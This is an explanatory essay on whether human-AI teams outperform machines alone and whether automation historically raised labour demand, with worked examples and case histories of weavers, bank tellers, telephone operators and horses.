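# Human-AI complementarity: reliable historical pattern or hopeful assumption?

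## What does "human plus machine beats machine alone" mean?

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do better together than either would alone. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, trace this hope to a 1960 paper by the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who looked forward to a tight coupling of human brains and computing machines. The former chess champion Garry Kasparov later said that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a very powerful machine alone, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *How man and machine can work together in the age of AI* (2020).

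In 2026 the idea is a common reply to people who fear that AI will take their jobs. In *AI's Biggest Impact May Be Making Workers More Valuable*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Jamison (2026) writes that history shows these fears are misplaced. Railways, telephones, electricity and bar-code scanners all changed work, and in Jamison's view they mainly made people more productive. At an institute event, speakers from finance, transport, telecommunications and utilities had said that AI was proving more useful as a complement to workers than as a replacement. Jamison grants that some occupations will shrink but expects people to adapt "as they always have".

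A comment piece published in The National a month later, *The future will not belong exclusively to either humans or machines* (2026), draws the same lesson from mechanised farming, electrification and the computer. Its author would rename AI "Amplified Human Intelligence" and expects judgement, creativity, trust and empathy to become more valuable as routine mental work becomes abundant.

Both pieces reassure workers that AI will make them better at their work, and that people who are better at their work stay in demand. Many people are open to that reassurance. A June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, cited in BNN Bloomberg's *AI will lead to labour shortages, Bezos says in optimistic talk* (2026), found that half of Americans fear AI could put them or someone in their household out of work.

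### Three claims in one

The reassurance runs together three claims that need quite different evidence.

The performance claim is that, on a given task, a person with AI gets better results than the AI would get alone. McCure (2026) makes this claim in the title of a TechRadar opinion piece, *Why Human+AI collaboration beats AI-only automation*. According to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the assumption that people plus AI will always outperform either alone has become central to how organisations deploy AI.

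The labour claim is about markets and holds that machines raise the demand for human work. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, made this claim at a Paris technology conference in June 2026, predicting that AI would "create a labour shortage". According to BNN Bloomberg, he argued that people have endless things to do and that AI will lower the barriers that now stop them. His prediction does not depend on whether a person can improve on a machine's answer.

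The durability claim is a forecast that the performance claim or the labour claim will stay true as machines improve. Anyone who cites the Industrial Revolution to reassure a worried translator is making this claim, because the precedent is reassuring only if the same pattern continues.

Jamison moves between the first two without saying so. The article's title is about workers becoming more valuable, while its closing lines are about workers becoming more capable. One of its examples fits neither, because it compares a machine with people and involves no team. Customers of the energy supplier Octopus Energy rate its AI system's emails above those written by people.

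The performance claim can be false while the labour claim is true. In the United States, aircraft mechanics work under a certified mechanic until they have the experience to sit the federal certification exams, as Acemoglu and colleagues explain. If a program diagnosed faults better than any mechanic, including one who used it but overruled some of its diagnoses, airlines would get the best diagnoses from the program alone. But if the law required a certified mechanic to sign off on every repair, and cheaper diagnosis led airlines to inspect their planes more often, they would need more certified mechanics for as long as the legislature kept the rule.

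The performance claim can also be true when fewer workers are needed. Suppose ten people assess claims at an insurance firm, and one of them, using AI, can now do the work of all ten with fewer mistakes than the AI makes alone. Human plus machine beats machine alone at this task, but the firm needs fewer than ten assessors unless it has ten times as many claims to assess.

Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of the payments company Block, described something close to this in February 2026, when the company announced layoffs of more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. "A significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more", he wrote in a letter to shareholders (quoted in Fortune, 2026). An executive's own account of a layoff deserves some caution. Dorsey was also comparing a small team that has AI with a larger team, which doesn't show how the AI would perform without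 any team. And one firm's cuts cannot refute the labour claim for a whole economy, because the people who leave may find work elsewhere.

### Synergy, augmentation and the missing baseline

Researchers test the performance claim against two standards, one much harder to meet than the other. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it augmentation when the human-AI team performs better than the human alone, and synergy when the team performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

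Synergy goes by other names too. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, use the term complementary team performance. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the same condition as an inequality. Let L be the loss, a measure of error over a set of cases whose right answers are known. The team achieves synergy on those cases when

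L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }

In words, the team has to make less error than whichever of its two members is better.

An invented example shows how much the two standards can differ. A reviewer checks 1,000 invoices for fraud and judges 80% of them correctly. An AI system judges 90% of the same invoices correctly. When the reviewer sees the AI's answers before making the final decisions, 87% are correct.

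| Who decides | Correct | Mistakes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 80% | 200 |
| AI alone | 90% | 100 |
| Reviewer with AI | 87% | 130 |

This is augmentation without synergy. Giving the AI to the reviewer removed 70 mistakes, and giving the reviewer to the AI added 30.

If the researchers had never run the AI by itself, they would have compared 87% with 80%, correctly found that AI cut the reviewer's mistakes by 35%, and reported a success. But a firm that kept a reviewer over every decision because of that finding would make 30% more mistakes than if it used the AI alone. A study cannot test for synergy without an AI-alone baseline, the measured performance of the AI without a person. Hemmer and colleagues point out that researchers who show teams outperforming individual people often do not check whether the teams also outperform the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed only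 experiments that reported all three figures, and on average these showed augmentation but no synergy.

Augmentation is still worth measuring. If law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the 90% option is unavailable and the useful comparison is 80% against 87%. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point, but add that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems implicitly expect synergy, since otherwise they would use the better of the two. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes AI's potential to complement people's work as one of the most common arguments for bringing it into a company. A manager can easily take that argument as a promise of synergy when the evidence behind it shows only augmentation.

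Even synergy is a fairly weak test. Ferrario and colleagues object that it is a yes-or-no measure that ignores the size of the gain and its cost. In the fraud example, a team score of 90.1% would pass, even though the reviewer's salary would buy only one fewer mistake in every thousand invoices. A person who is right 40% of the time and a program that is right 45% of the time would pass too if together they reached only 50%. People also want more from a decision than accuracy. A hospital or a court may care about fairness, or about having someone who answers for the result.

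Acemoglu and colleagues offer a more careful version of the reassurance. They expect that in most cases AI "will prove more effective at collaboration than at automation", because an automation tool must work almost flawlessly almost all the time, whereas a collaboration tool, like a doctor's stethoscope, can be useful while being far from infallible. They are right about the stethoscope, but that is a point about augmentation. Whether to let a machine work alone depends on how well the alternative would do. In the fraud example, the AI is far from flawless, with one error in ten cases, but the reviewer and AI together make more errors. Acemoglu and colleagues are clearly also considering how serious errors are, since their examples include a robotic surgeon that fails during a bypass operation, and a simple count of right answers doesn't measure that.

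### What economists mean by a complement

Much of the confusion comes from the word "complement". In economics, a complement is an input that raises the value of another input, so a machine complements labour when it raises what an extra hour of work is worth. A substitute is an input that replaces another, so cheaper machines lower the demand for the labour they replace. Neither definition is about who gives the better answer, and a machine can complement a worker even if the two never handle the same piece of work.

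A task is a unit of work within a job. Most jobs are "bundles of tasks that must be performed together", as the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu write in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. Radiologists, for example, read scans, but they also check findings against patients' histories, decide what is urgent, communicate the results and sign the reports.

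Suppose a radiologist spends half an hour per patient reading the scan and half an hour on everything else. If a program takes over all the reading with no human check, there is no human-AI team on that task, but each hour of the radiologist's time now serves two patients instead of one. The program substitutes for labour in reading scans and complements labour in the rest of the job. Hospitals will want more hours from radiologists only if the number of patients more than doubles, because a hundred patients now take 50 hours instead of 100.

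Pay can also rise or fall. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an electric cable stripper, which lets an electrician finish an installation faster. If the price of an installation falls enough to outweigh the rise in output, cable installers earn less. Suppose an installer completes 50% more jobs at a price 40% lower, and so earns 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the old income. Higher productivity therefore does not establish the labour claim, but the comment in *The National* treats it as if it does. Its author describes doctors and engineers who become more productive with AI and calls the result complementarity in the economists' sense.

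The labour claim also needs to specify which workers it covers and whether it concerns the number of jobs or pay. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool that guides untrained people through aircraft maintenance step by step. Airlines might then hire more technicians, but trained mechanics' pay would still fall, because expertise earns a good wage only when it is both needed and scarce. Of the five kinds of technology they distinguish, only the kind that creates new tasks for people unambiguously raises the value of human expertise.

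### What evidence would count

Researchers can test the performance claim by giving the same cases, with known right answers, to people alone, to the AI alone and to the two together. The people should do such work for a living. If the team does better than either alone, that supports the claim for that task and that system. If the AI alone matches or beats the team, the claim is false there. Users' enthusiasm or a firm's decision to buy the product is weak evidence either way. The method does not suit tasks that are impossible for a person or an AI alone but possible for the two together, because the team wins by default when the AI cannot do the job at all by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues note that such tasks may exist and leave them out of their analysis.

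The labour claim can be tested against wages, hours and employment. It would be supported if pay and hours rose in the occupations where AI has spread furthest, relative to similar occupations where it has not. If pay and hours in those occupations fell while output grew, that would count against the claim, at least for the workers concerned, though new jobs elsewhere could still make it true of the economy as a whole. Other causes can easily obscure AI's effect. Chicago Booth Review attributes the present shortage of radiologists partly to an ageing population, which would have raised demand for them with or without AI.

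The durability claim is the hardest to test, and a single experiment provides little evidence about it. Ferrario and colleagues stress that researchers can establish synergy only after the fact, once they know the right answers, and that nobody understands well how stable it is when developers update the AI or users learn. If an earlier version of the program in the invoice example had been right 70% of the time, and the reviewer had reached 84% with its help, that would have been synergy. With the new version, the AI alone reaches 90% and the team 87%, so the synergy is gone even though the team has improved.

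Showing that the team's lead is durable would therefore require either repeated measurements in which it persists across successive generations of AI, or a reason for the lead that better machines would not remove. A lead that shrinks with each new system is evidence against durability. The historical record bears on the labour side of the forecast only to the extent that the new machines resemble the old ones in what they leave for people to do. The comment in *The National* concedes that the present wave is "undoubtedly different in both speed and scale", but still relies on human adaptability. Farm workers, however, could adapt by moving to work that the machines of their day could not do.

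## What happened to occupations when machines took over part of their work?

People who expect human work to survive AI often cite the bank teller. In *Technology will take our jobs?* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Letzing counts tellers among the professions that have outlived predictions of their end. Barack Obama used the same job to make the opposite point in 2011. According to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), he gave the cash machine as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with far fewer workers. Depending on the years chosen, figures can be found to support either view.

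Weavers, tellers and telephone operators all lost a large part of their work to machines, and employment then rose in some of these occupations and fell in others. Their histories are evidence about the labour claim, that machines raise the demand for human work, but not about the performance claim, because nobody was asking whether weavers improved the cloth the loom made. A short calculation explains much of the difference in employment.

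### How much more must people buy?

The number of workers an occupation needs is the amount people buy multiplied by the labour in each unit. Suppose a machine removes a share s of the labour per unit, and sales then grow by a share g. Employment changes by the factor

(1 + g) × (1 − s)

If the machine halves the labour needed per unit, as in the radiologist example, s is 0.5 and employment falls unless sales at least double.

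In an imaginary town, 100 picture framers make 10,000 frames a year until a new cutting machine halves the work needed for each frame. The table shows what happens if sales then rise by 150%, or by only 40%.

| | Before the machine | Sales rise 150% | Sales rise 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames sold per year | 10,000 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Frames per framer | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Framers needed | 100 | 125 | 70 |

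The machine is the same in both cases and so is the framers' skill. Only the customers differ.

How much sales rise depends on how far the price falls and how strongly buyers respond. Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If wages were the framers' only cost, and competition passed the whole saving on to customers, the price would halve and employment would grow as long as the elasticity was above 1. But framers also pay for wood, glass and rent. If labour makes up 60% of the price, halving labour costs lowers the price by only 30%, and sales double only if the elasticity is nearly 2. If the owner keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't change and customers have no reason to buy more.

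The same trade can grow after one machine and shrink after the next. Suppose the first machine halves the work per frame and sales rise by 150%, so the town goes from 100 framers to 125. Years later a second machine halves the work again, but most households now own the frames they want, so sales rise by only 40%. The town then needs 125 × 0.7, or about 88 framers. Someone who studied only the first machine would conclude that machines create jobs for framers.

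### Weavers in factories and weavers at home

Cloth is the classic case of demand responding strongly to price. Bessen (2015) writes in *Toil and Technology* that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. Competition pushed the price of cloth down, and people bought so much more of it that the mills needed more weavers.

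By the formula above, after a 98% cut, output must grow fiftyfold to restore the original amount of weaving work. The growth in factory jobs doesn't prove that cloth sales grew that much, because factory weaving started from almost nothing and replaced weaving done at home.

Factory weavers' pay also rose eventually. Bessen argues that as the looms took over more of the work, the remaining skills, such as keeping several looms running at once, became more valuable, and late in the century weavers' wages rose sharply compared with other workers'. But factory wages had first stagnated for decades, until technical skills and training became standardised, so many people who went into the early mills would have retired or died before the increase.

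Bessen's article does not mention the weavers who had worked at home on handlooms. Knowable Magazine, drawing on a 2024 article by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, reports that one power loom could produce more cotton than 10 to 20 hand weavers and was too big for a cottage. The factories that housed these looms created relatively few jobs for the hand weavers they were displacing. In two Lancashire towns, the earnings of handloom weavers' families fell by half in the five years from 1814.

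British handloom weavers' earnings collapsed more than ten years before their numbers began to fall, so headcount alone would not have shown the collapse at the time. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) reproduces figures in which handloom weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833 and did not begin to decline in number until the 1830s.

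The dates also suggest that the power loom was not the only cause. Earnings in those Lancashire towns had already halved by the early 1820s, when factory employment began to climb steeply. The slump after the Napoleonic Wars probably contributed.

The power loom complemented the labour of the weavers who ran it and substituted for the labour of those who competed with it. A mill whose looms each made ten times as much cloth could charge much less per yard and still pay its weavers. A hand weaver made as many yards as before but had to sell them at the new price, so if the price halved, the family's income from weaving halved too. A mill job did not make up for everything the hand weavers had lost, since, according to MIT Stone Center, workers' conditions and quality of life deteriorated when the power loom arrived.

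### Bank tellers and cash machines

Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine on Long Island in 1969. The country had about 100,000 of them by 1990, according to Conversable Economist, and about 400,000 by 2015. Meanwhile, the number of bank tellers roughly doubled, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

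According to Bessen, cash machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers the average urban branch needed, from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks then opened more branches to gain market share, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. Tellers also counted less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them profitable services.

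According to the blog irvingwb, the economist David Autor argued in a 2015 paper that commentators exaggerate how much machines replace people and overlook how often automation raises productivity, earnings and the demand for workers.

In Bessen's figures, the number of tellers per urban branch fell by 35%, from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. That growth offset most of the cut, but the number of branches would have had to grow by 54% to keep every teller's job. By this rough calculation, urban branches ended up with about 7% fewer tellers in total (1.43 × 0.65 ≈ 0.93), so the national rise in teller jobs must be partly due to other causes. Lower costs per branch may not explain all of the new branches either, because state legislatures and Congress were loosening the legal limits on branch banking in the 1980s and 1990s.

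The popular version of the story usually stops here, and Bessen's branch figures end in 2004. In *Tellers*, an older edition of its outlook for the occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the earlier job growth to branch expansion and says branches have been disappearing as customers turn to online and mobile banking.

The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, to a little over 340,000, and job postings by almost two-thirds. The institute must have started from a lower count than the Ford School's 600,000, but employment has clearly fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the occupation will lose another 13%, or 44,700 jobs, between 2025 and 2035. That would leave about 300,000 tellers, roughly as many as in 1970, when the country had far fewer people. Letzing cites nearly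 the same figure as a sign of how well the job has lasted.

Cash machines took over tasks inside the branch but left customers with reasons to go there, many of which banking apps remove. Once customers stop coming, a bank gains little by opening more branches, and tellers lose their conversations with customers as well as the cash handling. It is also doubtful how much skill those conversations gave most tellers, since the Burning Glass Institute found that only 4% of them move up to better-paid roles such as loan officer.

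### Telephone operators and the dial

In the early telephone system, operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 they made up about 2% of working women in the United States and 4% of young, white, American-born working women, the group that the telephone company AT&T mainly recruited. Mechanical switching let callers connect calls themselves by turning a dial.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the fact that AT&T's local companies switched to dial one city at a time. They dated the switches from company records and newspaper reports, and compared more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Using the censuses of 1910 to 1940, they compared young women in each city before and after the switch with young women in cities that still had manual exchanges.

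Following the operators themselves was harder, because many had changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of them through an online genealogy site where users, mostly descendants, had linked their relatives to census records. They compared where most of these women were after ten years with the outcomes of women from the same neighbourhoods who had also been working and were of similar age and background.

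When a city adopted mechanical telephone switching, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Women who had been operators before the change were 8 percentage points less likely than usual to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Most young operators would have left within ten years anyway, so the effect on individuals looks small compared with the number of jobs lost.

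Operators over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of the job, fared worst. The changeover made them about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Among operators of all ages who still had work, it raised the share who had moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 51 of them had jobs, including 18 with the telephone company, but many had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

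Young women who entered the labour market after the change did better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in their employment rate. More of them became typists and secretaries, jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work. The youngest more often went into restaurant work, which paid less.

The employment estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with none of the lost jobs being replaced. The operator jobs lost to the dial were equal to about 0.7% of all young women in the group, and the margin of error on these women's employment rate is about 0.8 percentage points either way. The evidence on occupations is more convincing. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial and restaurant work rose by 1.3. The wage evidence is weaker, since Feigenbaum and Gross detected no fall in pay but could not rule out one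 of 10%.

Other employers took on the young women whom the telephone company no longer wanted, often as secretaries in local industries that had never had any. These jobs are an example of the new kinds of work that have appeared across whole economies. Dial telephones did not create them. Dialing saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, and AT&T usually raised its charges when it switched a city to dial. In the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, however, young women's employment fell after the changeover. Young women also seem to have taken longer to find other work in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which then employed mostly men.

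The dial telephone case therefore supports a narrower version of the labour claim than the bank teller case does. Employers still wanted young women's labour, but the dial had not made that labour more valuable, and employment recovered too late or in the wrong place to help many of the women who had lost their jobs.

### Why the outcomes differed

Americans were making more and more calls, so weak demand cannot explain what happened to the operators. AT&T turned to machines because the network was outgrowing its switchboards. Each new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing one, so the company needed ever more operators. After the changeover, machines connected the extra local calls, which would not have needed an operator however numerous they became.

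Rising sales protect workers only if each additional sale still needs some of their labour. When a machine removes 80% of the labour per unit, which is what AT&T's engineers expected in large cities, sales have to grow fivefold to keep employment level. At 98% they have to grow fiftyfold, and at 100% no increase is enough. Power looms left weavers a little work in every yard of cloth, and the market was large enough for that work to add up to jobs.

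The skill required by the remaining work affected pay more than the number of jobs. Running several looms was hard to learn, and weavers who could do it eventually earned more. In telephone exchanges, people still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which took experience. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of operators in the telephone industry fell by only 16%, from about 182,000 to 153,000. The number of young, white, American-born women among them fell by about 60%, according to census figures reported by Feigenbaum and Gross. Experienced women kept much of the remaining skilled work, and far fewer beginners could enter the occupation.

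There is broader evidence that the spread of automation within a job matters. In a model that Liu (2025) and co-authors built, better machines for a task replace labour in that task, and the effect on the whole occupation depends on whether they reach all of its tasks or only a few. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, a summary of research on two centuries of American data, reports a result that fits. Among occupations with the same average exposure to new technology, those whose exposure was more concentrated in particular tasks grew faster, by about 6 to 7 percentage points for each standard deviation of concentration. (A standard deviation is a measure of the typical spread between occupations.)

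An occupation is safer only while its exposure to automation stays concentrated in a few tasks. Cash machines took over a few of bank tellers' tasks, so an economist studying the job in the 1990s could reasonably have put it in the safer group. Online banking then extended automation to most of their other tasks. Radiologists are in the safer group for now, but automation could spread to more of their tasks too.

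Complementarity was temporary for tellers and operators, but it could last a long time. The number of tellers grew for about four decades after the first cash machine. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 73,000 in 1910 to 182,000 in 1930, although inventors had built the first automatic switching system in the early 1890s. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the way AT&T worked. Connecting calls was tied to nearly everything else the company did, so it had to adapt both the business and the machine to make them fit. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets.

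The end of growth in telephone operator jobs would have been hard to predict from the number of operators alone. The 1930 census counted more operators in the telephone industry than those of 1910, 1920 or 1940, although almost a third of the telephones in AT&T's system already had dials by then.

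## Why did human work keep its value across past waves of automation?

Mechanical switching eliminated more than half of the telephone operator jobs held by young women, but young women's employment rate did not measurably fall. Machines also took over most of the ploughing, spinning and filing that people once did, yet Brynjolfsson and McAfee observed in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that real wages and the number of jobs had risen fairly steadily across the industrialised world since the middle of the 19th century.

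How much past automation should reassure us about AI depends on why human work kept its value. If it did so because machines could do only a few things, the past is a weaker guide to what happens when a machine can do many.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat an economy as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) describes three forces that then determine how the demand for labour changes.

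Displacement is the loss of labour demand when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect raises labour demand, because cheaper production makes people richer and some of their extra spending pays for tasks that people still do. Reinstatement is the recovery of labour demand when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage.

Total wages equal national income multiplied by workers' share of it. Displacement lowers the share, the productivity effect raises the income, and reinstatement brings the share back up. For example, a country might have an income of 1,000, with people doing 60 of 100 equally valuable tasks and receiving 60% of the income. Machines then take over six of those 60 tasks.

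| | Income | Workers' share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Income grows by 5% | 1,050 | 54% | 567 |
| Income grows by 15% | 1,150 | 54% | 621 |
| Income grows by 5% and new tasks replace the lost six | 1,050 | 60% | 630 |

Without new tasks, total wages fall unless income grows by more than 11% (60 ÷ 54 ≈ 1.11). A machine that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces adds very little income, so it can be worse for workers than a much better machine that displaces the same people.

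Using data on American industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. All three changes came well before today's AI. They infer changes in tasks largely from changes in labour's share of income, so anything else that lowers that share, such as weaker trade unions, could be mistaken for automation.

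### Where new work comes from

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, looked for new tasks more directly. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and Census Bureau staff match the descriptions to an index of about 35,000 job titles. When several people give a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and excluded new titles that only reworded old ones. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already there.

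The additions included airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counsellor in 1970, and wind turbine technician and sommelier in 2010. Restaurants employed sommeliers long before 2010, but a title enters the index only when enough people hold it. Much new work is an old activity that has grown or become more specialised.

By this measure, about 60% of Americans at work in 2018 held job titles that the bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. These are rough estimates, because the bureau does not record how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if, say, 30% of an occupation's titles are new, 30% of its workers hold them. When they checked this against the full 1940 census, the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one, so 60% may be too high. The bureau also rarely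 deletes obsolete titles, which inflates the count of old ones and means the index can't be used to measure how much work has disappeared.

To find out what produces new work, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's job titles, which indicate what it produces, and with a government handbook's list of its workers' duties. They classed a patent as augmenting for an occupation if it closely resembled the titles, and as automating if it closely resembled the duties. For example, a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails was augmenting for nail technicians, and a 1976 machine for processing mail was automating for mail handlers.

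"Augmenting" here means that an invention improves what an occupation produces or widens its range. Experiments on human-AI teams measure augmentation in a different sense.

Augmenting inventions led to new job titles, while automating inventions had no clear effect on them. A 10% increase in an occupation's exposure to augmenting inventions raised its employment by about 0.36% over a decade, while the same increase in exposure to automating inventions lowered it by about 0.42%. Inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing, so Autor and colleagues based these estimates on the patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier.

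Occupations that received many automation inventions usually received many augmentation inventions too, with a correlation of 0.74 after 1980. In the later decades, automation seems to have harmed exposed occupations more than before, while augmentation helped no more than it had earlier, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too crude to settle the matter. This partly supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding, which came from different data.

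New work also shifted between occupations and pay levels, which a count of jobs would not show. Before 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Afterwards, it was mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. For people without a college education, new work in personal and health services made up for most of the loss of new middle-paid work.

The employment estimates compare occupations within the same industry, so they cannot show whether inventions raised total demand for labour. The evidence on pay is more encouraging. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) argues that new work offsets automation partly by creating new kinds of expertise, for which employers pay extra. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, this extra pay is four times as large for new work linked to technology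 as for other new work, such as conference planning. But the extra pay fades as more people acquire the skill, according to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*, so workers as a group need a continuing supply of new specialities.

### Why the remaining steps gained value

Many people kept their jobs in an altered form. The economist David Autor argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that automation complements labour as well as replacing it. Most work takes several steps, and when a machine makes some of them cheap and reliable, doing the others well becomes more valuable.

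Suppose a repair worth $1,000 takes three steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A technician gets each step right 90% of the time, so 73% of repairs succeed. Training that raised the technician's success rate on the last step to 95% would add about $40 to the value of the average repair (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × $1,000). If a machine takes over the first two steps and gets each right 99.9% of the time, the same training adds about $50. Automation leaves the technician with only one of the three steps but makes skill at that step more valuable.

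But this is true of any person or machine that does the last step. If a second machine can do it just as well and as cheaply, the technician gains nothing.

Autor argues that a step was so often left for people because programmers could automate only what they could spell out. People can recognise a face or write a persuasive paragraph without being able to state the rules they follow. Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, though an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out that it is a constraint on automation rather than a true paradox. As computers took over routine work with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, people's advantage in solving problems, adapting and inventing became more valuable.

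Autor saw two ways to automate work that relies on tacit knowledge. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until fixed rules are enough, as when a company lays out a warehouse to suit its robots, or they can use machine learning, in which a program learns the pattern from examples and nobody has to state the rules. Machine learning has improved a lot since 2015. No one has written down the rules for a good customer-service email, yet Octopus Energy's customers rate the emails its AI system writes above those written by people. Tacit knowledge was a good reason to expect people to keep such work in 2015, but it is much weaker now.

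The other explanations also depend on the limits of machines, though less obviously. Higher incomes support wages only if people spend some of the money on things that need human labour, and new tasks do so only if employers give them to people. Wind turbines created jobs for technicians because no machine could do the repairs. Autor and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 study that inventions may also create new tasks for machines, which the study could not measure. If machines could take on each new task as soon as it appeared, inventions would increase output without adding much to the demand for labour.

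Customers' wish to deal with a person is different, because a more capable machine does not satisfy it merely by being more capable.

### Sixty years of slow wage growth

The benefits of the Industrial Revolution took a long time to reach workers, even though its machines were limited. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares how fast output per worker and real wages (what a wage could buy) grew in Britain.

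| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

The worst years were from 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions came into wide use and the average real wage did not grow. Some workers, including handloom weavers, did much worse than the average.

The gains went to the owners of capital. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about half in the middle of the 19th, while capital's share rose from 20% to more than 40%. Allen argues that the new machines raised the demand for capital, which made capital very profitable. Owners reinvested their profits, and once the country had built up enough capital, wages began to rise along with productivity. Friedrich Engels published his account of the misery of English workers in 1845, just as wages were starting to rise.

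Some economists dispute this history and blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in the figures Allen uses, although Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that wages lagged behind output per worker when measured against the prices of what workers bought. But he finds that wages roughly kept up when measured against the prices of what workers made, so labour's share of income changed little.

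Both Allen and Crafts find that workers' living standards grew more slowly than their output, but if Crafts is right, labour-saving machines explain less of the gap. That difference matters for predicting how AI will affect the division of income, though it would have mattered less to working families at the time.

Allen's figures imply that output per worker rose by about 177% and the real wage by about 150% between 1780 and 1900. By 1900 someone could reasonably say that mechanisation had been good for wages, but there was little reason to think so in 1840.

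### The comparison with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief thought human work would not keep its value as it had in the past. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (Leontief, 1983), he predicted that people's role in production would shrink, as the role of horses in farming had when tractors replaced them.

Before that, machines had long increased the demand for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes several examples. A horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo along a canal as on a road, so when England began building canals in earnest around 1750, some people expected to need far fewer horses. But canals made transport so much cheaper that demand for it soared, and the country's total demand for horses held steady or grew.

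Railways threatened horses more directly. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, but had fallen to three million by 1960.

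Engines became able to do nearly all of a horse's work, but replacing horses still took decades. The first petrol tractors were enormous, and farmers could not use them to weed between rows of growing crops. According to a 1915 sales booklet, farmers would always have to keep some horses. A smaller general-purpose tractor came out in 1924, and rubber tyres and hydraulic lifts followed. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

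Productivity figures would not have warned of a fall in the value of human work, because output per worker can be high either when workers have become valuable or when few of them are left. Leontief points out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that as tractors replaced horses, the harvest per horse went up, because farmers brought in the same harvest with fewer horses. Calls per telephone operator would likewise reach their highest level when only one operator remained.

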